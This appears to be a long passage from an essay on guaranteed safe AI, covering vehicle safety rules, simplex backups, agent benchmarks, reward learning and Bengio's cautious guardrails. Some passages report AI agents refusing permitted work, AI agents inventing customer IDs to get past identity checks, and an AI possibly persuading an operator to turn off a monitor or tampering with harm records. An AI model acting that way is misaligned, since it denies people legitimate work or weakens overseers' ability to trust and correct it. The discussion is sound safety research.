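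The smaller gap is dangerous if the assumption behind it is wrong. If a car keeps a gap of 42 metres but can brake at only 4 m/s² because the road is wet, in the worst case it will hit the car in front at about 18 m/s (65 km/h). The proof would still be valid, because it assumes the car can brake at 6 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe choosing these numbers as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and they want regulators to choose them.

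Engineers can recover some usefulness by letting the rule depend on driving conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) calls a system's freedom to operate within its safety constraints *permissiveness*, and warns that people probably won't want to use a vehicle that keeps the same worst-case following distance on icy hills and flat dry roads. It proposes dividing driving conditions into narrow regions and proving safety in each one. The car then has to recognise which region it is in, and if it mistakes ice for dry road, it will follow far too closely.

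RSS leaves the car considerable freedom outside dangerous situations. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying RSS, explains that a car at a safe distance may speed up or brake freely within its physical limits. It has to follow a prescribed evasive response only when the gap becomes too small.

### The freezing robot

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This avoids predicting what anyone will do, but the set can be very large. A person in a crowd can step in any direction, for example, while a car in a motorway lane has few options.

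If each person may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s, after 2 seconds a person could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 3 metres. In a large hall with one person for every 10 square metres, scattered at random, these circles cover about 94% of the floor. After 3 seconds they cover 99.8%. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes how overly conservative predictions about each pedestrian together block every movement a robot could make. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*.

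Better prediction does not keep a robot from freezing in a dense crowd. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that a robot would freeze in a dense enough crowd even if it were given everyone's future path in advance, because each extra path takes up more of a fixed floor area. A row of people walking shoulder to shoulder leaves no gap, although they would step aside for someone coming the other way. A planner that treats their paths as independent of the robot's cannot represent them stepping aside for it.

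Trautman had the robot predict its own path and people's paths jointly, assuming that everyone makes room for everyone else. If a person does not give way, the robot's observations eventually outweigh that assumption and it goes round them. He collected data on 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A planner without the assumption behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best cooperative planner. Caution can be dangerous when it leads to wild evasive manoeuvres; one robot, for example, hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

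Trautman's planner used statistical predictions and had no proof of safety. A proof could use the same assumption, but it would not cover a person who walks on without looking up from a phone. Like the limit on braking in RSS, this assumption makes the machine useful by removing some possible events from the world model.

### Paralysis and lock-in

On a motorway or in a dining hall, the main hazard is a collision. An AI with an open-ended task could cause many kinds of harm, and nobody is sure how to specify them. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. The most cautious approach would require each plan to satisfy every candidate. If there are 50 candidates and each independently forbids 5% of useful plans, the share that remains is

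0.95^50 ≈ 8%.

With 100 candidates, only 0.6% of plans would remain. The result depends heavily on how much the candidates' forbidden plans overlap. If all 50 forbid the same plans, 95% remain, but if each forbids a different 5%, the first 20 rule out everything.

Losing 92% of plans may not matter much to a system that can easily generate more. Of every 100 it proposes, about eight would pass, and one of those might be nearly as good as the best. The loss is more serious when all the good plans share a feature that one candidate specification forbids. Every plan for giving a town an injected vaccine involves putting needles into people, so a rule against breaking anyone's skin would block them all. Giving unlikely candidates less weight, as Bayesian methods do, would let more plans through, but it could discount the one that is right.

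In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the critic who had asked about mental influence (probably Joe Collman) predicted that such caution would lead to paralysis. The AI might do nothing, or it might lock the world into whichever path the specifications rated least harmful. He pointed out that this path could be far from good, because safety specifications do not describe what people want.

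davidad agreed that an AI that does nothing was "the most likely failure mode". But he thought that people could probably specify some valuable and ambitious tasks without causing paralysis. His example was again the robots that install solar panels, which would have to avoid damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures. He accepted that such tasks might not be enough to end the "acute risk period", the years in which someone could still cause a catastrophe with AI. Even the solar example needs some care, since digging foundations kills worms and insects. If "animals" includes them, the robots will never start work.

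davidad expected lock-in only if researchers built the framework's treatment of causation or decision-making differently from the way he hoped. Forcing the world onto one path removes far more uncertainty than is necessary to keep the risk below a threshold such as one catastrophe per thousand years. He proposed an objective that would penalise this. Consider all the futures in which the AI's goal comes about, and how much everything else varies among them. The AI should achieve the goal while keeping everything else as close as possible to that natural variation.

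Suppose a local road stays open in 90% of the futures in which the panels go up. A plan that leaves the chance at 90% incurs no penalty, while one certain to close the road incurs log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, on a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Collman called this "a two-edged sword", because the specification leaves out many things that people want to be highly likely. If the local hospital keeps its power in only half of those futures, a plan that guarantees its power supply incurs a penalty of 1 bit, and so does a plan that guarantees a power cut. He also questioned the threshold, because a world with less than one catastrophe per thousand years could still be very bad, and it was not obvious to him that most such worlds would be acceptable.

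davidad also suggested limiting how far ahead the AI's objective extends, to reduce the damage from lock-in. Collman asked whether this would also remove any guarantee about what happened afterwards. For example, a proof that covers ten years does not rule out a dam failing in year 11.

Neither had experiments to draw on. For narrow tasks, davidad's position seems reasonable, because paralysis is easy to notice and people can loosen a rule that is too strict. Lock-in would be much harder to detect or reverse. But loosening rules is also dangerous, because an idle robot costs its owners money. They will want to remove whichever rule stopped it, and they may not be able to tell a false alarm from a real one.

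### Measurements on AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure the trade-off between safety and usefulness for AI agents that use software tools, such as booking systems and databases. Results from 2026 range from agents that can do almost nothing to agents that are both safer and more useful.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A second copy of the same AI model compared each proposed action with the company's policy and could block it. The checks intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, they succeeded at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder shop tasks. With the checks, the agents also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Many violations came from agents inventing customer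 IDs to get past an identity check.

The models in that study were small, and the checker was a language model that could make mistakes. If an agent used up its three attempts at an action, the software let the last one through. The results are therefore weak evidence about formal rules. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, also concluded that blocking unsafe actions did not ensure that agents completed whole tasks safely, and that no current system achieved both reliably at scale.

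Two systems published later that year did considerably better. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns a company's written policies into gates, which check each action before the agent takes it. In airline tasks, the share that agents completed without breaking an encoded rule rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. In shop tasks, it rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. The total number of completed shop tasks fell from 239 to 229, but the number completed with a violation fell from 52 to 11. Counting only completed tasks would therefore have made the agents seem less useful with the gates.

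He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, went further and verified the agent's plan before the agent acted. For example, an agent might plan to cancel a booking after checking that the customer made it within the past 24 hours, but without checking whether the passenger has already flown. The verifier finds the omission and the agent repairs the plan. A monitor also checks every action during the task, and if it blocks one, the agent can use the verified plan to find an alternative.

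In 207 tasks with four AI models, agents using Soteria broke none of the written rules and completed, on average, 1.7 times as many tasks as agents using the best alternative. The perfect record follows almost automatically from a monitor that blocks every violation, and it covers only the written rules, which an AI model drafted and people then checked against the policy. The higher completion rate is more informative because it suggests that a strict rule reduces an agent's usefulness less when the agent plans around it from the start than when it runs into the rule halfway through a task.

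Blocking an action can even help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases in which an agent was about to make a wrong change to a database without anyone noticing. The change would have made the task impossible to finish, so blocking it improved both safety and the success rate.

Airline and shop policies are unusually clear about what an agent may do. *ActPlane* (2026) covers a wider range of harms, with 361 tasks that an agent could complete only by doing something unsafe, such as leaking passwords or tampering with financial records. Automatically generated rules reduced unsafe outcomes from 106 to 28. But an agent that did nothing would have scored perfectly on this test, so it does not measure how much less useful the rules make an agent.

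*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested both whether agents refuse permitted work and whether they take forbidden actions. It used different versions of the same job, including one that looks risky but is permitted and one that looks routine but involves a forbidden action. The table shows some of the results. The agents worked in simulated environments, and AI judges scored them.

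| System | Permitted but risky-looking tasks completed | Safe on forbidden but routine-looking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with GuardAgent | 18.2% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with trained editor | 57.8% | 99.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

Most of the caution in this table comes from how developers trained the models. Only GuardAgent resembles a formal rule, since it uses an AI model to write a program that checks the agent's actions. It made GPT-5.5 slightly safer but reduced the permitted tasks the model completed by more than a third. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same guard raised safety from 91.2% to 98.9%, while completed tasks fell only from 36.6% to 36.4%.

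The trained editor is a smaller AI model that rewrites the agent's reasoning just before the agent chooses an action. With the editor, GPT-5.5 completed twice as many permitted tasks and was equally safe on disguised forbidden tasks, but its safety score across all types of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

### Who sets the price

Designers can make some of these improvements without making value judgements. If one agent completes more permitted tasks than another and is at least as safe on every kind of task, almost everyone would prefer the first agent. When no such improvement is available, someone has to decide how much usefulness to give up for more safety.

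When GuardAgent is added to GPT-5.5, the agent completes 182 out of 1,000 permitted tasks that look risky, compared with 578 when the editor is added instead. Out of 1,000 disguised forbidden tasks, it acts unsafely in 1 with GuardAgent and 5 with the editor. Choosing GuardAgent therefore means giving up 396 useful tasks to prevent 4 harmful actions, or 99 tasks for each. That tradeoff would be unreasonable if the harm were a rude email, but well worth making if it were an order for the DNA of a dangerous virus.

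The loss in usefulness also depends on how often forbidden tasks come up. If one in 1,000 tasks is forbidden and the rest are permitted but look risky, GuardAgent loses about 99,000 useful tasks for each harmful action it prevents.

No proof can show how much usefulness to give up for safety, so choosing that amount is itself part of specifying what people value. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, and their definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the specification to include society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation.

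For a narrow task, this is still much less work than writing down human values. The safe following distance between cars depends on four assumptions about response times, acceleration and braking, and regulators already make similar choices when they set speed limits. But an AI that helped run a health service would need a weight for every kind of harm it might cause and every benefit it might have to forgo. Making those weights consistent with one another would come close to writing a general account of what people value.

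The people who decide how strict a specification should be often don't bear the full consequences. If a test for dangerous viruses blocks a gene therapy, nobody can name the patients the therapy would have cured, but everyone would hear about an outbreak, so officials have a reason to make the test too strict. A company that runs delivery robots has a reason to make its specification too lenient, because it pays for every false alarm while pedestrians bear much of the risk of a collision.

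## Requiring only that the system can be brought back to safety

Some advocates of guaranteed safe AI think people can avoid much of this weighing of harms. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that nobody needs to specify a "holistic notion of safety" if the AI stays in states where a simpler, trusted backup could take over and bring the system back to safety. The verifier then has to check only that the backup could still do this.

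### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers call this design the *simplex architecture*. The computer scientist Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a sorting program. Suppose a team can prove that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove the same of a fast one. The team runs the fast program first, but lets it only rearrange the list, not add, change or delete items. A simple check then tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

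In a physical system, an action takes effect before anyone can check the result, so the check has to rely on a prediction. An *advanced controller*, which may be a neural network, proposes an action. The check predicts where the action would lead and determines whether the backup could still keep the system safe from there. If so, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup takes control until the system is well away from danger.

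The *recoverable set* contains every state from which the backup would keep the system safe from then on. It is smaller than the set of safe states. A car travelling at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop. If it is 60 metres from a wall, it has not crashed, but the backup can no longer prevent a crash. If it is 100 metres away and the AI proposes holding its speed for another second, the check rejects the proposal because the car would end up 70 metres from the wall, too close to stop. The backup then brakes.

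Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has complex control software written for that aircraft and a simpler second controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The complex software should fly the aircraft only within the range of conditions where the second controller could keep it stable.

Engineers can seldom calculate the recoverable set exactly. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to balance a real pendulum upright, and approximated the set with an ellipsoid that they expected to lie well inside it. They warn that the most dangerous error is to class an unrecoverable state as recoverable, because the backup then takes over too late. They found no such errors when they varied their model's parameters by 5%, though they note that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. They also left out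 the look-ahead step, partly to save computing time, so one bad command could in principle have pushed the pendulum beyond recovery before the check detected the problem.

### A backup that nobody has verified

The original design requires a proof that the backup works, which can be hard to obtain. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement by checking each of the backup's plans while the system runs. The check does not need to know how either controller works. At every step:

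1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup writes a plan that starts with this command and ends in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely.
3. The check simulates the whole plan.
4. If the plan is safe, the system stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

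The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow, even if both controllers are faulty. A check that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the advanced controller keeps control as long as its commands are recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the check accepts that plan.

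They tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft. The aircraft start evenly spaced around a circle, and the advanced controller sends each one straight towards the opposite side, so they would all meet in the middle. The backup uses neural networks from a system designed for only two aircraft, which give advice on when to turn. The table compares following that advice directly with using black-box simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

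| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, following the networks directly | Closest approach, black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With 3 and 15 aircraft, the check made a dangerous system meet its specification. With 4 aircraft, the networks alone were already safe, and black-box simplex let the aircraft pass much closer together because it intervened only as much as the rule required. The aircraft came nearly as close as the specification allowed, so whoever set the required distance at 1,500 feet largely decided how close they would come. In a test with 7 aircraft, lowering the required distance to 1,000 and then 500 feet brought them closer together each time.

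### Certificates that expire

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that while the advanced controller is in charge, the verifier in this design needs to check only a short way ahead, perhaps two steps. The long-term guarantee comes from how the backup's plan ends. In the F-16 tests, each plan had to end with the aircraft flying nearly level and moving apart, because they would never collide if they kept doing so. Real aircraft would eventually run out of fuel, so this state is permanently safe only in the model.

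Dalrymple and colleagues also rely on short periods when they suggest certifying an AI system for a limited time and renewing the certificate only if the system passes verification again. They give a simple calculation of why the length of the period matters. Suppose the verifier proves that the system will meet its specification for n steps in the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then

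Pr(system meets the specification for n steps in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 10⁻⁴, this is about 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 and 37% for 10,000. For a controller that makes a decision every two seconds, as in the F-16 tests, 100 steps take just over three minutes and 10,000 take about five and a half hours. The formula assumes the limit ε applies at each step, given that the model was right at every earlier step. Without that assumption, the guaranteed probability is only 1 − nε, which falls to zero at 10,000 steps.

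Renewing the certificate does not improve these odds by itself. A hundred consecutive certificates, each good for 100 steps with 99% probability, give only about 37% for all 10,000 steps. Renewal helps if engineers use each 100-step period to compare the model's predictions with what happened. If they can correct the model until ε is 10⁻⁶, the probability for 10,000 steps rises to 99%.

A time limit on each certificate also gives people regular chances to correct the specification. A company might discover after its first four-figure refund that a person should approve large refunds, and add that rule before the next period begins. Such corrections narrow the specification gap, provided people notice what went wrong and can still put it right.

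### What "recoverable" leaves to specify

The recoverable set is defined in terms of safe states, so someone still has to say which states are safe. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, describe a method that calculates the set automatically but needs a safety specification as an input. For two connected water tanks, the specification requires that neither level exceed 0.8 metres and that the second tank be refilled within a set time if it runs low. For a racing car, it requires the car to stay on the track and not linger on the kerbs. If the specification for the tanks had omitted the limit on water levels, the method could have counted an overflowing tank as a safe state to recover to, and the proof would still have been valid.

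The advocates' reply is stronger when the backup has a long record. The 747's control laws, for example, had been in use for more than 25 years. An instruction to keep a newer aircraft where those laws can fly it draws on that experience without anyone having to turn it into a list of hazards. This shortens the specification, but the record covers only conditions the 747 met and problems someone noticed. Few of the new tasks people want to give AI have a backup with such a record.

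The backup must also leave people in a tolerable situation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies simplex to systems built on large AI models, notes that the backup does not have to do everything the advanced controller does. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) simulated a self-driving car whose neural network had failed to notice an obstacle in its lane. The car hit the obstacle in all 10 runs without a backup and in none with one. But with the backup it never finished its route, because the backup's only response was to stop and the simulation ended there. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles don't move towards the car, so it does not cover a lorry hitting the stopped car from behind.

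Dalrymple and colleagues accept that switching a system off can be unsafe, as it is for a self-driving car on a winding road, and ask for a backup suited to each use. For office work, the backup may be people. But if a clinic has let an AI book its appointments for five years, it may have no staff left who know how to do it. The clinic would then be less able to recover from a shutdown, even though the AI never broke a rule.

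### Harms that nobody can undo

Simplex can prevent an irreversible harm if the specification names it. For example, its check keeps an aircraft from getting close to a mid-air collision. But requiring only recoverability means relying on people to repair any harm the specification leaves out, and some harms can't be repaired.

Suppose a grid controller cuts off a district for two hours before the backup restores the power. Every line and power station is back in its original condition, so by any engineering measure the grid has recovered. But a patient whose home ventilator stopped may have died, and a model of voltages and loads would not include the death.

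Released information is just as permanent. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an AI agent's action exactly: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup of a company's customer list satisfies the first condition but doesn't help once the agent has emailed the list to a stranger.

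Waghmare and Sufi applied their scheme to 536 software tools that AI agents can use. Of the 203 tools that do more than read data, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible and only 31 exactly reversible. The labels are drafts, and the counts don't reflect how often agents use each tool. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI's help, he moved 67 to a more serious class and 6 to a less serious one. Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. In their experiments, putting back an old copy of a file erased work someone else had since added.

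Some actions fall between these extremes because people can partly make up for them. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. They argue that a more capable AI cannot make an action it has already taken easier or cheaper to undo. Designers can reduce the difficulty or expense only by changing the tools or the order of work, for example by leaving irreversible steps until last. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run continuously, found that very few systems could undo their effects on the outside world.

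Lost trust can be hard to restore, and world models rarely include it. Operators can withdraw a false flood warning within a minute, but after three false warnings, residents may ignore the next one.

One remedy is to require a person's approval for anything the AI can't undo. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule of this kind on recordings of earlier agent runs. The rule required approval before any action that the agent could not exactly reverse or that might leak data it had read. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. It would also have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks where the researchers could identify one, though in 11 of them only because the rule treated visiting a web page as a possible leak. Because the test used recordings, it could not measure whether a person would have refused approval.

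That many requests may be acceptable in an office, but nobody could approve the decisions of a controller that acts every two seconds. The approach also relies on people to recognise harmful requests, which moves part of the specification back into human judgement. Nobody has to write that part down, but a tired reviewer can get it wrong.

### Where the specification gets shorter

Requiring only recoverability helps most with tasks such as keeping aircraft apart, preventing water tanks from overflowing and keeping power lines within their ratings, because people can describe the safe states with a few measurements and a simple backup can hold the system in them long enough for someone to step in. It also helps with software tested on a copy of a company's data, where an unexpected fault does no lasting harm.

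*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names electrical grids, supply chains and research and development as good uses for guaranteed safe AI in general. But whether a system can be brought back to safety can depend more on its particular task than on its industry. If a supply-chain system delivers office paper a week late, the company can apologise and send more. If it delivers insulin a week late, patients may die, so the specification has to rule out the delay in advance. A research system is recoverable while its results stay in the laboratory, but if it publishes instructions for making a dangerous virus, restoring the system from a backup won't undo the publication.

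## Specifications that are learned or left uncertain

A rule against delivering insulin late is easy to write once someone has thought of it. People can recognise many other harms when they see them but can't write the rules that would prevent them. A machine might infer such a rule from what people do, or it might consider several possible rules and act cautiously until it has more evidence. Either way, people write less of the specification themselves. Whether this narrows the specification gap depends on the data and assumptions that replace the written rule.

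### Inferring what people want from what they do

*Reward learning* uses evidence such as human demonstrations to estimate a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. A verifier could then check whether an AI system respects the preferences in that function. However, Dalrymple and colleagues report that even unlimited data from most sources is not enough to determine a unique reward function.

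Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward would not change which action is best. It matters when two reward functions fit everything people have done so far but differ on the best action in a new situation. Suppose a delivery robot learns from couriers who always leave parcels on the doorstep. They may be respecting people's privacy, or they may have found every door locked. When the robot reaches an open door, it should stay outside under the first explanation but put the parcel on the kitchen table under the second. Another million deliveries to locked houses would not show which explanation is right.

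The learner also needs a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many methods are highly sensitive to this model. For example, a hospital system might learn from a nurse who answered 80 of 100 alarms during night shifts, and compare two explanations: she wants every alarm answered, or she does not care and answers half of them by chance. If the designers assumed that people fail to do what they want only 1% of the time, the record favours indifference by more than 10 billion to one. If they assumed that tired nurses miss 20% of alarms, it favours the explanation that she wants every alarm answered by more than 200 million to one. More data of the same kind would make the system more certain of whichever conclusion it had reached from its designers' assumption.

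The learned reward function is also hard to inspect, because it is typically a neural network that people cannot interpret. Reward learning therefore gives up much of the advantage of a written specification, which people can audit. It can still narrow the gap between the specification and what people want for something like a comfortable driving style, where demonstrations are plentiful and passengers can say whether the ride suits them. For rare and serious harms there are few demonstrations, so the learned reward function depends mostly on the designers' assumptions about people.

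### Assistance games

A robot that is unsure what someone wants can ask. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues built this possibility into a mathematical game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Researchers now often call it an *assistance game*. A person and a robot both act in the same world, and both receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

Here s is the state of the world, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, but both players start out knowing the probability of each possible value. Because the person and the robot share the reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, so the designer does not need to add teaching or learning as separate goals.

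A robot might have to book a flight for someone who wants either the cheapest or the fastest, without knowing which. The right choice earns 10 points, the wrong one loses 20, and asking first loses 1. If the robot is 60% sure that the person wants the cheapest flight, booking it earns −2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), while asking earns 9, so the robot asks. Once it is more than about 97% sure, it books without asking. A bad model of human behaviour that makes the robot too certain can therefore also stop it from checking.

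Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verifier could require the robot to be "provably beneficial" to the person within such a game, for example by requiring the person's expected reward to be at least as high with the robot as without it. The proof would average over the possible values of θ and rely on a model of how people act on their preferences. If θ covers only price and speed, a robot could be provably beneficial and still book a stopover in a country where the traveller faces arrest. The robot would not learn of this danger by asking whether the traveller wants the cheapest or the fastest flight.

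A robot can also do worse by misjudging whether a person is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares "literal" people, who simply act on their preferences, with "pedagogic" people, who choose their actions to teach the robot. Robots can likewise be literal, treating what they see as ordinary behaviour, or pedagogic, treating it as a lesson. The paper proves that in any game with a shared reward, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does better than a pedagogic robot with a literal person. Missing a lesson is therefore less harmful than seeing one where there is none, as the robot might if the traveller once took a slow flight only because a friend was on it.

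Assistance games improve on passive reward learning because the robot can ask about differences that it knows are important. However, someone still has to choose the possible values of θ and the model of the person, and the proof assumes both.

### Neural networks as terms in a rule

Another approach keeps the written rule but uses a neural network to define its difficult words. Dalrymple and colleagues place this at level 4 of their eight-level scale of specifications. The rule "never move when a person is within 0.3 metres" is precise except for the word "person", which nobody can define in camera pixels. A network trained on photographs can supply a working definition.

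Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, developed this idea using the example of a stop sign. One network, f, drives the car. A second, g, which they call a *specification network*, only detects stop signs. For every possible camera image x, the verifier tries to prove that

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

The proof shows that the driving network f obeys the specification network g, but the developers have to trust that g recognises stop signs. If g detects 98% of the stop signs on real roads, the proof guarantees that f will brake for at least 98% of them. It also guarantees that f will brake every time g mistakes an advertisement for a stop sign. If g never detected a stop sign, any driving network would satisfy the specification, so the proof is worth little without evidence that g is accurate.

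That evidence comes from testing. The developers could have tested f on the same photographs, so for a single car the proof may add little. The proof is more useful if many manufacturers share one specification network. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies could provide such networks as references. Experts could then test one network thoroughly, and each manufacturer could prove that its own car obeys it. To avoid shared mistakes, Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data from the network it checks.

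In experiments by Xie and colleagues, the verifier proved that small networks for recognising traffic signs agreed with specification networks trained to detect one type of sign each. The images were only 16 by 16 pixels, which they think explains the success. When they tested the same property on networks for recognising handwritten digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case it finished.

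*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) describes a way to check reports that an AI model writes about medical images. Software translates the findings into logical statements and compares them with the report's diagnoses, using rules that GPT-5.2 drafted from clinical guidelines and clinicians corrected. This can catch a diagnosis that does not follow from the findings, but it does not guarantee that the findings match the image. For example, if the model overlooks fluid around a lung and reports that the lung is clear, the findings and diagnosis agree and the report passes.

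*RepV* (2025) applies a similar idea to plans. A language model judges whether a plan follows a rule written in ordinary language, and a formal tool checks the plan against a logical version of the rule. The paper defines safety as agreement between the two. Agreement is some evidence that the logical version is a good translation, but the original rule and its translation could both leave out the same hazard.

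Designers can reduce the harm from recognition errors by having the network report its uncertainty. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a component which detects pedestrians also report its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which its answer is reliable. If those conditions fail, it should report "unknown", which the rule can treat as "person". This helps only when the network can detect that a situation is unfamiliar. Designers can sometimes avoid defining "person" at all, for example by requiring that a car not hit anything, although the car still has to detect what is in front of it.

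Neural terms narrow the gap for words like "stop sign", because people largely agree on what counts as one and can test a network on thousands of examples. "Injured" is harder, because a network that has learned to recognise broken bones may not recognise slow poisoning, and an AI that searches for high-scoring plans may find harms that the network misses. The rule would still look complete to someone reading it, because the gap is now in what the network recognises.

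### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

A system can keep many possible answers, each with a weight, instead of relying on one learned answer. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has developed this approach with several groups of colleagues. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of theories, each of which gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. The theories can differ about how the world works or about what counts as harm. As evidence arrives, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the theories that predicted it better.

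In this example, a warehouse robot is considering whether to open an unlabelled drum:

| Theory | Current weight | Chance of harm if the robot opens the drum |
|---|---|---|
| The drum holds water | 90% | 0.1% |
| The drum holds detergent | 9% | 2% |
| The drum holds acid | 1% | 50% |

The weighted average is about 0.8%, which is far too low if the drum holds acid. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose two estimates that are more cautious. The first is the chance of harm under the theory for which weight times chance of harm is largest. Here that is the acid theory (1% × 50%), so the estimate is 50%. They prove that after enough independent observations, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the number of observations needed can't be determined from the theorem.

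The second estimate does not need independent observations. It goes through the theories from most to least likely and keeps each one whose weight is at least a share α of the total weight so far. It then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it has kept. If α is 5%, the acid theory drops out and the estimate is 2%. If α is 0.5%, the acid theory stays in and the estimate is 50%. The guarantee is:

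if α < δ × (initial weight of the true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

The true theory therefore has to be on the list from the start. If it begins as one of 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and an α that small can keep many alarming but false theories under consideration.

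The experiment used exactly this many theories. For up to 25 turns, an agent chose among ten levers whose average payoffs it had to learn. If a payoff exceeded a certain level, the machine exploded and the game ended, a setup meant to resemble a conflict between profit and safety. With α close to zero, the safety check rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to one, it rejected few actions and usually underestimated the danger of levers that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With values in between, it did about as well as a check that used the simple average.

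The agent knew from the start that "harm" meant an explosion, so the experiment tested uncertainty about the world, not about the meaning of harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues say that developers would need a process that produces data about harm, instead of having to write down a safety constraint. They leave that process to future work.

They do analyse one ambiguity in the meaning of harm. In one theory, harm counts when it occurs, and in another, only when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of evidence can separate them. A reward learner that had to pick one might pick the wrong one. If α is small enough, the cautious method keeps both, and if tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the system can avoid it. This is an advantage over learning a single specification, because designers do not have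 to know which definition is right, as long as the right one is on the list with enough weight. The specification gap is smaller, but it remains in the choice of list and initial weights.

### A harmful event stated in ordinary words

A later theoretical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), uses a far larger list of theories and has people describe the harm in plain language. It proposes an AI system called the Predictor, which only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training data separate facts from claims. The data can include "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a fact, but they include a flat-Earth website's statement only as something the website said. Training moves the Predictor's estimates towards the *posterior*, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed body of data.

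People choose a harmful event H and state it in words. One of the paper's examples is that the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to compare two probabilities:

increase in risk = logit Pr(H if the answer is released) − logit Pr(H if it is withheld),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), and a decrease counts as zero. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

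Nobody has to choose a single reading of H, because the posterior can give weight to several. Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of persuading an operator to turn off a monitor. On a broad reading, this counts as reducing people's ability to inspect the system, but on a narrow reading, only technical sabotage counts. If the chance of H is otherwise 0.1% on both readings, the result depends on how much weight the broad reading has:

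| Weight of the broad reading | Pr(H) if the answer is released | Increase in risk | Result with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.1% | 3.5 | Withheld |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.7 | Withheld |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.1 | Released |

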